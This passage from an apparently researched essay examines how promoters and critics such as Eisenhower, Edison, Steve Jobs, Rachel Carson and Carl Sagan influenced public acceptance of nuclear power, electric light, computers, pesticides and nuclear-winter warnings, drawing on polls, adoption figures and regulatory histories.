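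The "progress" package presented nuclear power as part of society's commitment to technology and economic growth, and for two decades it had almost no competition. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, the national media paid little attention. Gamson and Modigliani contrasted this with the coverage of Three Mile Island 13 years later, when journalists had several other packages to choose from. The "public accountability" package portrayed companies as putting profit ahead of safety without being held accountable, and the "runaway" package portrayed nuclear power as something people had started and could no longer control. Two others treated nuclear power as a poor investment and favored solar energy and conservation, respectively.

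Supporters of nuclear power had the argument of "progress", and after the oil embargo of 1973 they could also promise independence from foreign oil. But the accident at Three Mile Island fit their opponents' framings much better. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites a *Time* cover with an ominous picture of the reactor and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare." Gamson and Modigliani also found a "devil's bargain" framing, which Bolsen and Cook's *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006* dates to the period after the accident. On this view, nuclear power brings real benefits but will sooner or later cause terrible harm, and people are already too committed to it to get out easily.

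Gamson and Modigliani thought media coverage helped explain some puzzles in the polls, including the decline in support before Three Mile Island and the rebound once the publicity died down, but they did not argue that the media simply caused the change in opinion. In their account, a package spreads when it fits popular culture, has powerful sponsors and suits the way journalists work, and people combine what they see in the news with their own experience and conversations. The study can't show whether the coverage or public opinion changed first.

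### Promises, regulators and accidents

The promoters promised too much. *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power* cites an official forecast from the early 1970s of 1,000 American reactors by the year 2000. In mid-1984 there were 86. Diablo Canyon, a plant in California, had taken 17 years and $5.6 billion to complete. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa (2001) says he thinks the industry lost its credibility by claiming that reactors were safe, that their electricity would be cheap, and that waste posed no insurmountable problem.

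The promise of cheap power probably mattered least to the public. Rankin and colleagues found that when pollsters asked people to name the benefits of nuclear power in their own words, only a minority mentioned its price. Most of the objections were about safety. High costs did more to weaken support among electric companies, which canceled 40 reactor orders in the four years before Three Mile Island. Rifas, a publisher of educational comics who has written about the controversy, points out that the anti-nuclear movement made plants more expensive to build and run by winning tighter regulations.

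The second explanation is that the public had no independent judge of nuclear safety. The AEC had to both encourage a nuclear industry and regulate its safety. Congress supervised it through a single joint committee, which worked in hard-to-find offices in the Capitol with armed police at the door. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but by then many people doubted official assurances of every kind.

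The accident at Three Mile Island gave the public more reason to distrust nuclear power's promoters. Operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling pumps, and perhaps a third of the reactor's core melted. The first public alarm came more than four hours later, from a pop station's traffic reporter who had wondered why firemen were gathering. Officials then warned for days of a hydrogen explosion that could not happen. The head of the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission later said that he and his colleagues had been "like blind men stumbling around in the dark."

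Polls from the weeks after the Three Mile Island accident suggest that it hurt the public's opinion of the people in charge more than its opinion of nuclear plants. A week after the accident, 67 percent called the plants very or somewhat safe, slightly more than in October 1978. But majorities consistently said that the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had concealed the danger. After that, expert support was of limited use. Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power* found that most scientific experts still strongly favored nuclear energy even as public opposition grew.

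Accidents are the most popular explanation, and they clearly moved opinion, but Three Mile Island can't explain the orders canceled before 1979 or the second, larger fall in support after 1980. The British journalist Henry Fairlie, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), blamed scare coverage of the accident for almost paralyzing nuclear power in America. The accident killed nobody, and an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers nearby in the next six years.

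In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa linked that later fall to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, which came when the astronomer Carl Sagan was also warning of a "nuclear winter" after an atomic war. If he is right, the old association with the bomb had come back. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition* argues instead that support rises and falls over the long run with people's sense that energy is scarce. Oil prices fell in the early 1980s, and the shortages of the 1970s faded from memory. Rankin and colleagues had found that believing the country needed nuclear power to escape dependence on Arab oil influenced people's views of a nearby plant almost as much as fear of an accident did.

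Both explanations fit the dates, and the polls can't distinguish between them, but the energy explanation also accounts for 1979. Support may have survived Three Mile Island that year because many Americans were worried enough about fuel to accept a technology they did not much trust. They would have lost that reason to accept it once the need seemed to pass.

### France built reactors without a famous promoter

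France ordered most of its reactors after the oil shock of 1973. The prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced the program in 1974, and the state-owned electric company carried it out. Messmer was not a public visionary like von Braun, and few people outside France would recognize his name. By 1985 reactors supplied about half of the country's electricity, compared with 14 percent in the United States.

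Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, compared how far the industry in each country could rely on the government not to change its mind. Opponents of the American program could try to stop it in many places, including the courts and the ballot. In 1980 Oregon voters passed a measure requiring voter approval for any new nuclear plant, although voters in Maine, Missouri and South Dakota rejected restrictions. French voters had no comparable ballot measures.

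France also weakens the argument that having regulators promote nuclear power limits how many reactors a country builds. It built its reactors even though its safety inspectors worked inside the Ministry of Industry, which was backing the program. The French were not necessarily enthusiastic, and in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident in Japan, 56 percent preferred gradually phasing out nuclear power to replacing the old plants. A government with enough control over construction can build reactors that the public only tolerates, as France's did.

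### Nuclear power and the five tests

Eisenhower was the best-known of the three promoters, and he had supporters well beyond his own party. But as president he had many other things to explain, and few people remember him mainly for reactors. Haber reached a large television audience but did not become a household name. Strauss had authority as chairman of the AEC, but even the industry he was helping did not believe his most famous prediction.

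Opponents of nuclear power kept repeating Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" because it was short, memorable and wrong, so the repetition didn't indicate success, as it normally would. In 2003 the chairman of the industry's own trade group complained that the phrase had plagued nuclear power since its early days.

The campaign's effect is easiest to trace in policy. Eisenhower's speech led to an international atomic agency and to programs that spread reactor technology abroad. The campaign is much harder to credit with changing opinion, since most Americans were already hopeful in 1945. Support has also recovered long after Strauss and Haber's time. In May 2026, Bisconti Research found that about three-fourths of Americans favored using nuclear energy, a record for its survey. Bisconti's figures tend to run high, though. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear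 support* (2025) compared four polls from that year, and Bisconti's showed the most support.

The promoters did worst at showing people something concrete. A rocket launch is a spectacle, but a working reactor produces only electricity, which looks the same whatever its source. By the early 1990s nuclear plants supplied a fifth of US electricity, but Benson thought virtually no Americans knew it.

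## How did Edison and Steve Jobs make unfamiliar machines acceptable?

Thomas Edison and Steve Jobs sold machines that, unlike nuclear reactors, people could switch on for themselves, and both men tried to make those machines seem less strange at first. Edison made electric light resemble the gas light his customers already had. Jobs described the computer as a tool when many people saw it as a rival. Edison also spent several years trying to make the public afraid of a competitor's electricity, with much less success.

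### An imitation of gas

In 1878 Edison, already world famous for the phonograph, visited a Connecticut workshop to see its arc lamps, which made light from a continuous electric spark and suited public squares better than living rooms. A week later, according to Rutgers University's *Conceiving the System*, the New York *Sun* published his plan to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan. Electric mains would run under the street, as gas mains did. Inside each building, wires would run through the old gas pipes to lamps in converted gas fixtures, and a meter would record the customer's use. Housekeepers could then send back their gas meters, Edison told a reporter, and "No matches are required." He had invented almost none of this system yet, according to Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023).

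One of Edison's notebooks describes his goal as an "exact imitation of all done by gas." Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas studied this imitation in a 2001 paper. AcaWiki's summary, *When innovations meet institutions*, lists several examples: lamps about as bright as gas, central generation, enormously expensive meters like those of the gas companies, and incorporation as a gas company. According to Silberzahn's *How innovators negotiate entrenched mental models. Lessons from Thomas Edison* (2023), a gas flame gave about as much light as a 12-watt bulb, and Edison deliberately kept his lamps that dim although electricity could produce much brighter light.

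Hargadon and Douglas called this "robust design." The designer uses some details to make a new product look familiar, plays down others, and leaves room for people to find new uses later. Edison had later uses in mind from the start, and told the same reporter that the wire bringing the light could also run a sewing machine or cook dinner.

Some of the resemblance between electric and gas lighting was practical rather than persuasive. Gas customers were used to turning off one lamp without affecting the others, so electric lamps had to work that way to be useful. The evidence for robust design is also thin. Hargadon and Douglas compared electric light with Edison's phonograph and Prodigy, an early online service, which they thought were too radical for people to understand. But they knew how all three had turned out, and the phonograph eventually sold very well. Silberzahn's claim that Edison's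 system replaced gas within 14 years overstates the speed of the change. Edison wrote in 1889 that people used electric lighting "only to a very limited extent," and in 1920 only about a third of American homes had electricity.

### New Year's Eve at Menlo Park

Many experts expected Edison's lamp to fail. John Tyndall of the Royal Institution in London thought the arc lamp would probably always be the most economical electric light. Henry Morton, president of the Stevens Institute of Technology, called Edison's bulb a "conspicuous failure" and argued that adding more bulbs would waste much energy.

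Edison used a lamp with high electrical resistance, which needs only a small current. The power a wire delivers is its voltage multiplied by its current, but the power it wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage and halving the current therefore delivers the same power while wasting a quarter as much, so the copper wire can be thinner and cheaper.

Hardly any newspaper reader could check that argument, but anyone could look at a lamp. On December 31, 1879, some 3,000 people came to Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, according to *Edison's Little Globe of Sunshine* (The Attic, 2021). Twenty bulbs lit the walkway and two dozen more lit the tables inside, where Edison switched lights on and off and talked to investors. One reporter wrote of "a veritable Aladdin's lamp."

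The visitors saw the lamps work for an evening. The filament behind that year's breakthrough had lasted a little over 13 hours. Edison only later settled on the bamboo that burned for hundreds of hours, and his Manhattan system did not open until September 1882. Works in Progress reports that he kept one of his mechanics away from investors because he felt the man could not tell truth from what Edison called "deferred truth." Edison did eventually produce a lasting lamp, but the crowd would have been just as impressed if he had never found the bamboo.

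### Edison as a warner

Edison's company supplied direct current, which flows one way, at low voltage. From 1886 his rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it before it enters a house. At ten times the voltage, the same wire wastes one hundredth as much power. Westinghouse could therefore use thin wires and put his generators on cheap land, while Edison needed a station in the middle of every district.

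The Edison Electric Light Company responded with *A Warning*, an 1887 pamphlet that reprinted reports of horrific deaths from high-voltage alternating current. The next year Harold Brown, an electrical inventor, joined the campaign. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) describes how he experimented on animals in Edison's laboratory and, in July 1888, killed a dog with alternating current before an invited audience at Columbia College. His circular letters put "executioner's current" in bold type. By 1890 he was blaming alternating current for thirty deaths. Westinghouse's agents investigated and found only one that it might have caused. The electric lighting industry's association passed an equally unbelievable resolution declaring that neither current was dangerous.

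In March 1889 Brown was seeking an ordinance against high-voltage alternating current in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and asked Edison for a few lines to show the mayor. Edison sent a signed testimonial. Brown then asked him to support a $5,000 scheme to buy Westinghouse generators, partly for New York's first electric executions and partly for a public test that would "head off investors." Frank Hastings, the Edison company's secretary and treasurer, sent Brown a list of Missouri officials who should each get a pamphlet. A New York newspaper printed these letters that August.

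Historians disagree about how directly Edison was involved. Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry* reports that he was paying Brown behind the scenes. Rutgers University, which publishes Edison's papers, says that his lighting interests, but not Edison himself, were crucial to getting the Westinghouse generator that New York used to execute William Kemmler in 1890.

Edison also campaigned under his own name. In October 1889 a man died among the electric wires above a New York street while several thousand people watched. Within days Lloyd Bryce, the editor of the *North American Review*, telegraphed Edison to ask for an article quickly, before the public forgot too much "to give full weight to even your words." In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison assured readers that he did not intend to be an alarmist. He also told them that alternating current through any living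 body "means instantaneous death," that burying the wires would only move the deaths into houses and shops, and that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. He wrote that the low-voltage direct current his own company sold was harmless.

He probably believed most of this. Rutgers University describes his motives as mixed, but says he sincerely believed that alternating current did more damage to living cells than direct current and that high voltage did not belong in public streets. High-voltage lines killed at least five people in New York in the last four months of 1889. Edison understood the danger better than almost any of his readers, but even those who trusted his knowledge had good reason to doubt his remedy, because it would have outlawed his main competitor's product.

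Westinghouse's side had demonstrations too. Carlson (2019), in *Edison and Tesla's cutthroat 'Current War' ushered in the electric age*, describes the inventor Nikola Tesla on a Columbia stage in 1891 with 250,000 volts passing across the surface of his body. Tesla used a high-frequency current, which doesn't stimulate the nerves and muscles the way the current in a street wire does, so his survival, like the death of Brown's dog, proved little about the safety of street lighting.

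The scare failed commercially. In December 1888, Westinghouse claimed he had taken orders for 48,000 lights in October alone, compared with 44,000 in a year for the Edison company. Hughes notes that opponents of an 1890 Virginia bill on the matter pointed out that only two of the state's fourteen towns with electricity used Edison's system. Westinghouse won the contract for the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. By 1896 a plant at Niagara Falls was sending alternating current 26 miles to Buffalo, which *What Was the War of the Currents* treats as the unofficial end of the contest.

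The best explanation is that utilities, not householders, chose the current. Alternating current was cheaper to build and run, as Edison half admitted in his own article when he complained that companies used high voltages only to save on copper and land. Worried customers had few ways to stop them, whereas opponents of nuclear plants later had courts and ballot measures. The animal experiments in Edison's laboratory did have one lasting result, which was to help lead New York to adopt the electric chair.

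### The "giant brain"

Fear of computers began with what people called them. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) was one of the first popular books about them. In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin compared early press coverage with surveys of attitudes and concluded that such images may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work.

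People who think of a machine as a brain will wonder whether it can do their job. Penn State describes cartoons from the period; in one, a boss tells an employee that the company has an electronic brain and doesn't pay him to think. The manufacturers had to run a public relations campaign, which included testimony before Congress, to persuade people that computers would not destroy jobs. IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., insisted on calling one early machine a "calculator." Mangrum explains in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* that a "computer" had until then been a person who did sums for a living, and Watson didn't want to suggest that the machine would replace one.

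Fear of computers was never universal. A 1970 study of North American attitudes found that people saw computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines." The same person could hold both views. Turkle's *Computer as Rorschach* (1980) describes an airline ticket agent who first called the computer a passive object under its operators' control and later in the same conversation spoke of it almost as a person. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), more than a third of respondents felt that computers dehumanize society to some extent, and about a quarter expected them to take more jobs than they created.

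Home computers brought a more practical anxiety. *When people feared computers* quotes a 1983 magazine cover story on "computerphobia," whose symptoms included being afraid to touch the machine in case it broke. The same story acknowledged that "Computers won't make toast or vacuum a carpet," so buyers could reasonably ask what a computer was for.

### The person and the tool

For years, Jobs explained the computer by likening it to a bicycle. He had read a comparison of how efficiently different animals travel, in which humans did poorly on foot but well on a bicycle. In a 1990 documentary, he called the computer "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds."

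Comparing the computer to a bicycle puts the person in charge. A bicycle goes nowhere without a rider, and nobody worries that it will take their job. The word leads people to think about how much more they could do with a computer, rather than whether it might outdo them, as "giant brain" does. Watson's "calculator" had much the same purpose, but it only made the computer sound harmless, while Jobs also gave people a reason to want one.

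Jobs presented the iPhone in the same way when he introduced it in January 2007. He flicked through a list of songs with a finger and spread two fingers to enlarge a photograph. Then he found a coffee shop on a map, called it, ordered 4,000 lattes and canceled the order. At each step, he used the phone to do something ordinary that a person might want to do.

At the Macintosh launch in January 1984, Jobs pulled the computer out of a bag, and it gave a short speech in a synthesized voice. A talking computer is uncomfortably close to a giant brain, but this one was small, and its speech included a joke about not trusting a computer you can't lift. Two days earlier, Apple's Super Bowl commercial had shown an athlete hurling a hammer at an enormous face on a screen, and many people took the face to represent IBM. Like Edison, Jobs was inviting the public to fear a competitor.

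Jobs also presented products as more capable than they yet were. Andy Hertzfeld, one of the Macintosh's programmers, later wrote that the machine on stage had four times the memory of the one customers could buy. The iPhone prototypes crashed so often that Jobs had to demonstrate their features in an order his engineers had found unlikely to cause a crash.

Jobs faced the hardest test of his manner at an event on July 16, 2010, after reports that the new iPhone 4 lost its signal when people held it in a certain way. In *As the AI Communication Crisis Mounts, Here's Steve Jobs*, Siegler (2026), who was in the audience, calls the event a masterclass. Jobs opened with a slide reading "We're not perfect," spoke for half an hour, and then took questions for 45 minutes with two colleagues. He sometimes paused for several seconds before answering, and sometimes said he did not know. He argued that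 every smartphone had the problem and that few customers had complained, and he offered buyers a free case or their money back.

Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who lists every way that buried nuclear waste might leak. Jobs had an easier task, because he had only one iPhone fault to explain, the worst it could do was drop a call, and he had a remedy to hand out. Siegler, who thinks the AI industry needs someone like Jobs, makes a good case that Jobs calmed a hostile room. It is harder to say whether he changed what buyers thought. Apple sold a record number of iPhones that quarter, but the phone had been selling quickly before he spoke.

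### Most of the growth happened without him

Adoption figures are a better measure of public acceptance than the applause. Jobs left Apple in 1985 and returned around the start of 1997. The percentages below are from Census surveys. The last two rows are as reported by Infoplease's *U.S. Households with Computers and Internet Use, 1984–2014*, and the rest are as reported by the U.S. Census Bureau.

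| Year | Households with a computer | Adults using one at home, school or work | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | 18.3% | Launches the Macintosh |
| 1989 | 15.0% | 28.1% | Away from Apple |
| 1993 | 22.8% | 36.0% | Away from Apple |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 47.1% | Back at Apple |
| 2000 | 51.0% | | Running Apple |
| 2007 | 69.7% | | Introduces the iPhone |

Computer ownership more than quadrupled between 1984 and 1997, though Jobs was away from Apple for nearly all of that time. It grew faster after he came back, but the share of homes with internet access also more than doubled between 1997 and 2000, which gave people a new reason to buy a computer of any brand.

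Most computer buyers did not choose Steve Jobs's machines. By 1997, Apple made fewer than one in twenty of the personal computers sold worldwide. The company had crippling losses that year, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Edison vs. Westinghouse* reports that it accepted $150 million from Microsoft, its old rival.

Price explains more. The Macintosh cost $2,495 at launch, when a family could buy a Commodore 64, a much simpler machine, for about $200. By 1997 large manufacturers were selling full personal computers for under $1,000. The Census Bureau attributed the growth in computer ownership in the 1980s to lower costs and more software, according to Tech Monitor, and in 1989 only 4.8 percent of households with incomes below $15,000 owned a computer. Money was not the only barrier, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer ownership up sharply in the 1990s* (1999) found that 66 percent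 of households headed by someone who had attended graduate school owned one in 1997, compared with less than 12 percent of those whose head had not finished high school. Better-educated people earn more, but they are also more likely to have used a computer at work.

Jobs could still have influenced people who never bought an Apple product. The Macintosh let users point at pictures on a screen with a mouse instead of typing commands. Microsoft adopted the same approach in Windows, which ran on most personal computers sold in the 1990s, so millions of people learned on a machine that worked much like a Macintosh. This is the strongest argument for his influence, but it is more about his products than his speeches. He also shares the credit with the researchers at Xerox who had developed much of the approach before Apple adopted it.

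### Trying it first

The sociologist Everett Rogers offered another explanation in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), a review of how new practices spread. He argued that people accept an innovation sooner if they can first try it on a small scale, a quality he called trialability. His best-known example was hybrid seed corn in Iowa. Farmers usually planted it on a small part of their land first and switched the rest after seeing the harvest.

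People could try computers before buying one. In every Census survey from 1984 to 1997, many more adults used a computer somewhere than had one at home. In 1989, 37 percent of workers used one on the job, while 15 percent of households owned one. By 1997, 70.8 percent of enrolled children used a computer at school. Employers and schools had paid for these machines, so people could learn that touching a computer would not break it without having to buy their own. Office workers often had no choice, so their trial was less voluntary than a farmer's test plot. The figures also can't show that using a computer at work led anyone to buy one.

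In late 1984, Apple let customers with a credit card take a Macintosh home overnight to try it. About 200,000 did, but sales stayed below Jobs's hopes. Apple's work with schools probably mattered more. Jobs lobbied Congress unsuccessfully for a tax break on donated computers, but he then got one from California, and Apple gave about 9,000 machines to schools there.

Von Braun and the nuclear industry couldn't offer the public a similar trial, because people can't sample a small part of a Moon landing or try a reactor for one night.

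### How much credit they deserve

Edison and Jobs both became famous far beyond their industries. Edison was a living symbol of American inventiveness for more than fifty years, according to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, and people still draw a light bulb to mean a bright idea. Jobs is so famous that the historian Patrick McCray had to explain leaving him out of his "visioneers." It is harder to establish whether the public trusted them. There were no pollsters in 1889, and people could buy a Windows computer without having any opinion of Jobs.

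Edison and Jobs were both best at showing people something concrete, and their words were easy to repeat. But the phrase "executioner's current," used to attack alternating current, was as memorable as anything Edison wrote about his lamps, and direct current still lost.

The evidence doesn't show that either man changed public opinion by speaking. Edison had his largest effect through a lighting system that people could use without learning much. He also tried to use his reputation against a cheaper product, but this failed within a few years. Jobs can claim credit for a California tax law and for a way of using computers that his competitors copied. Fear of computers was already fading in offices and classrooms where nobody had heard him speak.

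## How did Rachel Carson and Carl Sagan make distant dangers believable?

Readers had reason to doubt Edison's warnings about alternating current because his company sold direct-current systems. Rachel Carson had no rival product to sell when she warned Americans about pesticides in 1962. Ten years later, the federal government banned most uses of DDT, the most familiar pesticide. The astronomer Carl Sagan was probably better known than Carson when he warned in 1983 that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth, but it is hard to point to anything a government did because of him.

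### An invented town and some real farms

DDT is cheap, kills many kinds of insects and stays poisonous for years. Armies used it against typhus and malaria in the Second World War, and farmers took it up after 1945. Scientists were already warning about it by then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), but widespread public concern came only with Carson's book. Carson had tried to interest *Reader's Digest* in the subject in 1945, when she was a biologist and editor at the US Fish and Wildlife Service.

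By 1962 Carson already had a large audience. *The Sea Around Us*, her 1951 book about the oceans, had won the National Book Award, and she had become the country's leading nature writer. *The New Yorker* printed the first of three excerpts from *Silent Spring* on June 16. According to the Environment & Society Portal, an environmental history site, the *New York Times* ran a headline five weeks later saying that "Silent Spring" was now a noisy summer. The book did not come out until September 27.

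*Silent Spring* (Carson, 1962) opens with a farming town where the birds have vanished, the hens' eggs don't hatch and a white powder lies in the gutters. Carson then tells readers that the town is imaginary, but that every one of its misfortunes has happened somewhere. The availability heuristic helped her, since most Americans could picture a spring morning without robins more easily than a pesticide residue of a few parts per million.

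Most of the evidence in Carson's *Silent Spring* comes from real places. In 1955, hop growers in Washington and Idaho treated their fields with the insecticide heptachlor, on the advice of agricultural experts and manufacturers. Within a year the vines were dying. The damage stopped exactly where the treated ground stopped, so anyone at the edge of a field could see the cause. The growers replanted, and the new roots died too. Four years later the soil still contained heptachlor.

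Carson named specific chemicals and gave amounts. She answered the claim that a pound of DDT to the acre is harmless by citing apple orchards where repeated spraying left 30 to 50 pounds to the acre in one season. She listed her sources in more than 50 pages at the back of her book. Naming a chemical also gave householders something to look for on a label and officials something to restrict, which a general complaint about pollution would not have done.

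Carson also asked for less than her opponents claimed. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," she wrote. That December she told the Women's National Press Club that she objected to current methods partly because they controlled insects badly, according to the Library of America (2018). She wanted testing before use and methods that killed only the pest. *Reading Rachel Carson*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, argues that what she opposed is much clearer than what she favored. Her tone could also mislead. She called chemical contamination "a central problem of our age" in the magazine, but "the central problem", alongside nuclear war, in the book.

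### What else Americans were afraid of that year

Other authors had written about the misuse of pesticides before Carson, but hardly anyone had noticed. Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* attributes her success first to her fame and her prose, and then to earlier scares. Nuclear tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and the first pollutant she named was strontium 90, a product of nuclear explosions that lodges in bones. She could then explain that pesticides, like fallout, were invisible and passed from soil to plant to person. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government had announced that some cranberries contained a weed killer known to cause cancer in rats, and few people bought cranberries that year.

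The thalidomide scandal reached the American press in the same months as Carson's *New Yorker* excerpts. Doctors abroad had given pregnant women this sedative for morning sickness, and many of their babies were born with severe deformities. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the drug off the American market. In *Letters to Dr. Kelsey*, a study of Kelsey's mail, Warsh (2018) argues that thalidomide, fallout and the excerpts together convinced many Americans that unregulated science threatened their own families.

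Carson could not have planned for *Silent Spring* to coincide with the thalidomide scandal. The same book in 1955 might have sold well and changed little. It is equally possible that thalidomide would have led only to stricter rules for drugs if nobody had just written about farm chemicals.

### The industry's reply

Velsicol, which made the insecticide chlordane, threatened Carson's publisher with a libel suit. Monsanto published a parody of her opening chapter, describing a world starving for lack of pesticides. The manufacturers' trade association spent $25,000 on a public relations campaign, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*. In an introduction to Carson's book, her biographer Linda Lear puts the whole industry's spending at a quarter of a million dollars.

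Much of the attack on Carson was personal. In a speech, she listed some of the names her critics had called her, including bird lover, cat lover and priestess of nature. They also pointed out that she had no doctorate and no university post. Lear thinks her independence became an advantage, since the scientific establishment could not easily dismiss someone outside it. Her critics would also have had trouble finding an employer to complain to.

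On April 3, 1963, CBS broadcast an hour-long program, "The Silent Spring of Rachel Carson." It drew 15 million viewers, according to Lineberry at History.com, about 30 times the 500,000 copies the book had sold by then. *The CBS Report That Helped 'Silent Spring' Be Heard* (Weeks, 2007) describes children walking behind a truck spraying a fog of mosquito killer. Robert White-Stevens, a chemical company spokesman in a lab coat, assured viewers that registered pesticides were harmless if used as labeled, and predicted a return to the Dark Ages if people followed Carson. Carson, speaking from her home, said "We simply don't know" what the effects would be on children exposed from birth.

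White-Stevens had promised viewers complete safety, so a single poisoned river could prove him wrong. Carson had claimed only that nobody had checked, and officials on the same program largely agreed with her. The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration said the book was making "all of us" look again at their responsibilities. We don't know how many viewers changed their minds, but Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution the next day.

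The excerpts had also disturbed President Kennedy, who asked his science advisers to investigate. The President's Science Advisory Committee published its report, *Use of Pesticides*, on May 15, 1963. The panel, which included James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that people had been "generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides" before *Silent Spring*. Governments rarely credit an author so directly, though the panel based this statement on its members' experience and published literature, not on a poll.

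Carson and the press took the report as a vindication, and on several points it was. The panel wanted to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides. It found that regulators had set legal limits for some of them, including dieldrin, although nobody had found a dose that was harmless to laboratory animals. It listed the federal campaign against fire ants, which Carson had called ill-conceived, as a failure. But the panel also insisted that pesticide use continue, and found that residues in food sold across state lines were low. Volunteers who swallowed up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day had shown no apparent ill effects over 18 months. The report supported Carson much more on wildlife and official ignorance than on harm to people.

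### Ten years to a ban

*Silent Spring* did not begin the decline of DDT. The dates below come from EPA's history and its 1972 press release, *DDT Ban Takes Effect*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957–58 | The Forest Service bars DDT spraying near water on its land, and the Agriculture Department starts reducing its own spraying |
| 1959 | American use peaks at nearly 80 million pounds |
| 1962 | Carson publishes *Silent Spring* |
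| 1967 | Environmental groups begin taking DDT to court |
| 1967–70 | The Agriculture Department cancels permission for many uses |
| December 1970 | The new EPA takes over pesticide regulation |
| January 1971 | Under a court order, the EPA moves to cancel all remaining uses |
| June 1972 | The EPA bans nearly all remaining uses from the end of the year |
| December 1973 | A federal appeals court upholds the ban |

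By 1971 use was down to about 13 million pounds, so more than four-fifths of the fall came before the ban. The agency attributed the fall to insect resistance, better products, public worry and government restrictions on spraying, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Carson was responsible for some of the worry and, through it, some of the restrictions, but even without her, farmers would have stopped using a poison that no longer worked.

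The law changed faster than the use of DDT did. Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* explains that before 1962 the government regulated pesticides mainly to ensure that they worked and that sellers weren't cheating farmers. Congress then added safety to the labeling rules, and in 1972 it required pesticide regulation to protect health and the environment. By then, an oil spill off Santa Barbara, a burning river in Cleveland and the first Earth Day had added to the pressure.

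Even the new agency needed pressure to act on DDT. It twice refused to stop sales immediately, citing a lack of evidence of an imminent hazard, and then held seven months of hearings with 125 expert witnesses. When the appeals court upheld the ban, one environmentalist called it the first time a citizens' group had permanently stopped a nationwide environmental harm and had an appeals court affirm it (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974).

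The DDT ban exempted public health uses and exports, yet Carson's critics have since blamed her for millions of malaria deaths in Africa. The World Health Organization did stop spraying DDT against malaria, but according to the Environment & Society Portal, it stopped because mosquitoes had become resistant, largely from the overuse of DDT on farms.

Carson had less success with her wider aim. The substitutes for DDT included organophosphates, which she had also warned about. They break down sooner but are more dangerous to handle, and the government had to run a program to teach farmers how to use them. The head of the Rachel Carson Council told Weeks that by 2007 Americans were using more pesticide than when Carson wrote the book.

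### How burning cities could cool the Earth

Sagan taught astronomy at Cornell University and had presented *Cosmos*, a popular television series about the universe. He and four colleagues were studying how a nuclear war would affect the weather. Warheads exploding over cities would start enormous fires, and the heat would carry black soot from burning oil, plastic and wood high into the air. The soot would block much more of the incoming sunlight than of the heat leaving the ground, so the land would cool. Soot that rose above the rain clouds could stay up for months, because no rain would wash it out.

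How dark it would get depends on the smoke's optical depth, *τ*, which is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is *e*<sup>−*τ*</sup>, which is about 37 percent at an optical depth of 1 and 5 percent at 3. Tripling the smoke would therefore turn a gloomy day into near darkness, and nobody could measure in advance how much smoke hundreds of burning cities would produce.

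*Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), published in *Science*, called its results "necessarily imprecise" but judged that the most likely effects were serious, including land temperatures below freezing. A companion paper by biologists said that human extinction could not be ruled out.

### The magazine before the journal

Sagan told the public about nuclear winter nearly two months before *Science* published the paper on December 23, 1983. He described it on October 30 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished it were "only a ghost story", as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Parade* reached 10 million Americans, according to NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*, though a critic of the theory, writing for the Independent Institute, gives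 its claimed readership as 50 million.

In the *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) used a simple comparison to argue that the world had far more nuclear weapons than deterrence could need. The arsenals equaled about a million Hiroshima bombs, but fewer than 3,000 cities had 100,000 people or more. In the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) proposed cutting the arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could set off a nuclear winter.

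Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) objected that running a publicity campaign before a scientific paper came out was very unusual and that most scientists thought it harmful. In Sagan's defense, *Science* had already accepted the paper. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* notes that he considered nuclear war the greatest threat facing humanity, so he may not have wanted to wait for the journal to publish it. But Carson had mostly gathered findings other scientists had already published, whereas Sagan was announcing a calculation few other scientists had been able to check.

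Later modelling predicted less cooling. The original model simulated a single column of air over land, so it left out ocean heat and the winds that carry it inland. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model that included both. They concluded that a global apocalypse was very unlikely and that temperatures would be more like autumn than winter. That much cooling could still ruin harvests and starve people far from the war. They published in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made his case for disarmament.

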